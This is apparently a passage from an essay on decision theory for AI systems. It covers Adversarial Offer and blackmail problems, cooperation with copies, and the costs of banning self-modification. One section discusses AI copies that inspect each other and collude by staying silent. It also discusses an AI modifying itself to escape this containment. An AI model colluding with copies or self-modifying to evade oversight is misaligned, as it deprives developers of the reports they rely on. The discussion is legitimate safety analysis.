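Cohen still has a good point about human designers, even in that version. A developer who would rather release a compliant AI than get nothing is as exposed as a CDT agent, whatever theory the AI uses. The loss specifically from CDT depends on how far back opponents look and whether they can tell where a successor came from. If opponents can't tell, they have less reason to hold out, because some of the tough proposers they meet will come from builders who would never have given way.

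Cohen's last reply was that the first very powerful AI might have no such opponents. To count as a success, it would have to be able to prevent any serious challenger from arising, and it would then gain nothing from a better bargaining theory.

### Extracting money from a causal reasoner

In many of these cases, a defender of CDT can say that the agent makes the best of a bad situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, looked for a case where a CDT agent gives money away even though it could leave without loss. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes for a dollar each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put three dollars in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer and seller both believe her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

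Whichever box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller was wrong, so the buyer can expect

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25 dollars.

An EDT agent buys nothing. A CDT agent uses the probabilities it had before choosing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted a purchase of the first or second box, and p₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. The agent therefore values the better box at no less than

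0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 dollars,

and buys it. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The CDT agent knows on Monday that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents, even though it could have kept its money by refusing both offers.

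The seller needs very little skill at prediction. The agent will take one of the two boxes, so she is right half the time even if she guesses, and if she does any better than that, she can set the prize so that she makes a profit. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects the agent to leave. The agent values the better box at $1.05 or more, but the box it takes contains only 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average. Humans are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

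A causalist could reply that a true CDT agent would be unpredictable. That is hard to defend if the agent is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code. The agent could toss a coin, but ordinary CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking the better box. A seller who can see the coin can also empty both boxes whenever the agent uses it.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. In the version he prefers, a choice has to be best according to the agent's beliefs when it chooses. An agent about to take the first box thinks it is probably empty and the second is probably full, so it can't settle on the first, and the same applies to the second. It can't settle on refusing either, because it would then expect both boxes to be full. Schwarz says it should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will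 end, the agent makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent. If she can, as is usually the case when she can run an AI's code, no choice is stable, and Schwarz thinks either that refusing is best or that there is no rational advice to give.

Another possibility is to make the agent more cautious. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon, 2025) considers a similar case with two boxes that contain $100 between them and an envelope that contains $40. A predictor puts all the money in the box it expects the agent to leave, or divides it equally if it expects the agent to take the envelope. An ordinary CDT agent never takes the envelope, because one of the boxes always has an expected value of at least $50. But an agent that gives less weight to uncertain gains, by squaring their probabilities, can value each box at $31.25 and take the envelope.

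In Adversarial Offer, the same weighting would make an agent refuse a box that it thinks has a one-half probability of being full, because 3 × 0.25 − 1 is negative. But as the agent becomes more confident that it will refuse, it also becomes more confident that the seller has filled both boxes, and eventually even a cautious agent wants to buy.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a modification that seems more promising for a safeguard. The agent could keep several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution under which it does worst. If the first box is probably empty under one distribution and the second is probably empty under another, the agent buys neither. The distributions don't change with the act, so this seems compatible with the causal restriction. In the serve/push example, the worst case for both acts is the distribution that makes the hard goal most likely,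 and serving is still better by 5. But the modification would make the AI more cautious elsewhere. It would pass up the gamble worth 120 points under the easy goal if even one of its distributions gave that goal a probability below one third.

Self-modification helps only if it happens before the seller makes her prediction. An AI that binds itself by then will install a rule against buying. If it binds itself on Monday, after the prediction, it compares complete plans and sees that refusing both offers is better than paying the 20 cents. But it still thinks that one of the boxes is worth buying, so it installs a plan to buy that box, and takes an expected loss of 25 cents instead of a certain loss of 20.

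### Copies and distant agents

A CDT agent also loses by failing to cooperate with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma, and the loss can grow with the number of similar agents. In a thought experiment that goes back to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, twenty similar reasoners each choose between giving $2 to each of the others and taking $5. A CDT agent takes the $5, because that is better for it whatever the others do. Twenty CDT agents therefore get $5 each, when they would have got $38 each (19 × $2) if they had all chosen to give.

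An AI's copies lose less from the restriction if they all serve a standard set by a single deliberation. Schwarz remarks that a tragedy of the commons cannot arise among agents that care only about the total good. Such copies could still miss a chance to work together. Suppose a joint task gains 10 if two copies take part and loses 1 if only one does. A CDT copy takes part only if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above 1/11, whereas a logical copy takes part at once. In practice, a short message beforehand would usually be enough for the copies to coordinate.

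Cooperation with distant agents is more speculative. If the universe is infinite, it may contain many agents that reason much as the AI does but are too far away to exchange signals with it. An EDT agent that promotes their values may take this as evidence that they are promoting its own. A CDT agent sees no benefit in the exchange. Its successor doesn't either, because creating the successor did not cause the correlation with the distant agents.

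Cohen's critic thought that most of the value we could create might lie in this kind of cooperation, so building a CDT agent could be a catastrophic waste. Cohen replied that actions have causal consequences but no logical ones. An agent that rewrites itself changes which code runs on its hardware, but it doesn't change the output of any algorithm or any mathematical axiom. He would devote perhaps 0.1 per cent of AI safety resources to the possibility, and thought even that was high.

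The critic answered that CDT also depends on fictions, because an agent performs only one of the acts it considers and the causal consequences of the others are imaginary. Cohen considered causal counterfactuals much less fictitious, since what an agent does can at least affect the world it lives in.

Someone who sides with the critic still has to explain when the choices of two distant agents depend on each other. The agents might need similar source code, or it might be enough that they tend to decide alike over some range of problems. The answer could enormously change the number of possible partners, and so the size of the loss.

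The deliberators might eventually conclude that cooperation with distant agents is both possible and very valuable. An AI under the causal restriction would then be trying to meet a standard that gave great weight to cooperation it could not pursue.

### What the alternatives lose

EDT has expensive failures of its own. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem, a trading AI has heard rumours of a scandal involving the head of a company it has invested in. It puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4 per cent, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

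An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, and refusing would mean there is one. Losing 100 million is better than losing 150 million, so it pays, although the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Its average loss is

0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars.

A CDT agent refuses. Its average loss is $0.6 million (0.004 × $150 million), all from the scandal. A logical agent also refuses, since the scandal doesn't depend on its algorithm.

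The EDT agent pays because paying is a sign of something it wants to be true, which is also why it would push in the serve/push example. Some defenders of EDT say that an agent with enough self-knowledge would stop treating its own act as evidence, but Soares and Fallenstein present this case as one where that defence fails. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, agrees, because the correlation between paying and the good outcome is perfect.

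Logical decision theories avoid most of the traps described so far, but nobody has a satisfactory account of the counterfactuals they need. The agent has to ask what would be true if its algorithm gave an output it does not give. Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways to make sense of this question, one of which adds logical connections to a causal graph. The agent would then have to recognise its own algorithm wherever it occurs, even in another programming language, and work out what its choice implies for programs that only partly resemble its own.

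The other method searches for proofs. Starting with the best outcome, the agent looks for a policy and a proof that the outcome would follow if its program chose that policy. In Retro Blackmail, it finds that refusing leads to no loss, so it refuses. But the method goes wrong on a program that can only output "Low". Suppose Low, Medium and High lead to outcomes worth 1, 2 and 3. The program provably never outputs Medium, and anything follows from a false assumption, so there is a valid proof that Medium would lead to the outcome worth 3. The search may therefore recommend Medium, even though High is better.

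In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises a similar objection. Mathematicians often suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, in order to derive a contradiction. If supposing a different output works the same way, every consequence follows from every choice. Schwarz also describes a case where functional decision theory seems to do badly. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist. Because he values existing, he follows the theory by having children and is miserable, whereas a CDT agent in his place would not have them.

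Logical agents can also lose at bargaining. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and an AI each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the AI is an excellent predictor and writes 9. The AI predicts this and writes 1. Its skill at prediction has put it in much the same position as the CDT agent in the ultimatum game.

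### AI systems that check one another

Designers may not always want an AI to cooperate with its copies. Suppose a developer has two copies of an AI inspect each other's work, and each can either report the other's faults or keep quiet. The payoffs are those of the copied prisoner's dilemma, with silence as cooperation. Copies that use logical or evidential decision theory both keep quiet, so each gets 2 and the developer learns nothing. CDT copies report each other, so each gets only 1, but the developer gets the reports it wanted.

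This argument for CDT is an inference, but Casper makes a related suggestion that even a superintelligent system might have a lasting weakness in its decision theory that makes it choose badly in unusual situations but hardly affects its normal performance. Some of these weaknesses could help people contain the system. CDT could be useful in this way only if the AI kept it.

If the AI can turn itself into a cooperator before it is copied, it avoids the disadvantage of the restriction and the developer loses the benefit. The developer would therefore have to copy the AI before it can modify itself.

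The benefit also depends on rewarding the copies separately. If both serve the standard from one deliberation, and both think the developer is getting in the way of it, CDT gives them no reason to report each other. Even selfish CDT agents can collude by ordinary causal means if they can exchange messages or expect to deal with each other again, so a developer would also need to limit communication. In experiments by Kundu and colleagues, most of the language models that played the one-round dilemma cooperated once they believed the other player was similar enough. Current training therefore does not seem to provide this safeguard by default.

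### How often a deployed AI would pay

Schwarz thinks that Newcomb's problem "practically never arises in worlds like ours". The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has argued that none of the proposed real-life examples is a true Newcomb problem. He challenged others to describe one fully and to explain how a rational person could come to hold the beliefs it requires. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) disagrees with both and presents scenarios meant to be realisable.

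The challenge is easier to meet with an AI, which has good reason to think that anyone who can run its program can predict it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that rarity is a weaker defence when somebody can profit from creating the problem. Nobody has much to gain by offering strangers a million dollars in a box, but a seller who can predict a CDT agent can earn 25 cents from it each time she makes her offer.

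Such people would need access to the AI's program, or enough experience with the AI to predict it well, and the AI would have to control something worth taking. Most people who use a deployed AI never see its weights, but its developer does, and so would a thief or anyone who downloads an openly published model. The original version is probably the easiest to obtain, because it may exist in many places before the AI has a chance to change itself. The lasting losses therefore matter more than the division between early and late predictions might suggest.

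The table shows what happens if designers forbid self-modification to protect the causal restriction. In the second column, the AI can bind itself only after its original code exists.

| Problem | CDT, may not change | CDT, may change | EDT, may not change | Logical theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail, code read after the change | pays | receives no demand | pays | receives no demand |
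| Retro Blackmail | pays | pays | pays | receives no demand |
| Evidential Blackmail | refuses | refuses | pays | refuses |
| Adversarial Offer, predicted after the change | buys | declines | declines | declines |
| Adversarial Offer, predicted before the change | buys | buys | declines | declines |

A ban on self-modification thus makes permanent the losses that an AI could have removed by modifying itself. In the earlier example of an AI worth 100 units, the ban stops it from gaining 12 units by adopting a new rule. The loss would be larger under LCDT, because an agent that cannot count on its own later decisions also gives up much of its ordinary planning.

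The AI may still be able to commit itself by outside means. In Counterfactual Blackmail, before the researcher reads its code, the AI could sign a contract to forfeit $60 million if it ever pays a ransom. Paying would then cost $160 million and refusing $150 million, so it would refuse, and a researcher who knew about the contract would leave it alone. In Retro Blackmail, it would see no reason to sign, since it thinks a contract would not affect the instance the researcher is studying.

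The AI's operators could instead require that large payments be approved by people with a firm policy against ransoms, whether or not the AI saw any point in this. The AI's own willingness to pay would then matter much less. Someone with its original code would have to predict the approvers, and the code would reveal little about them.
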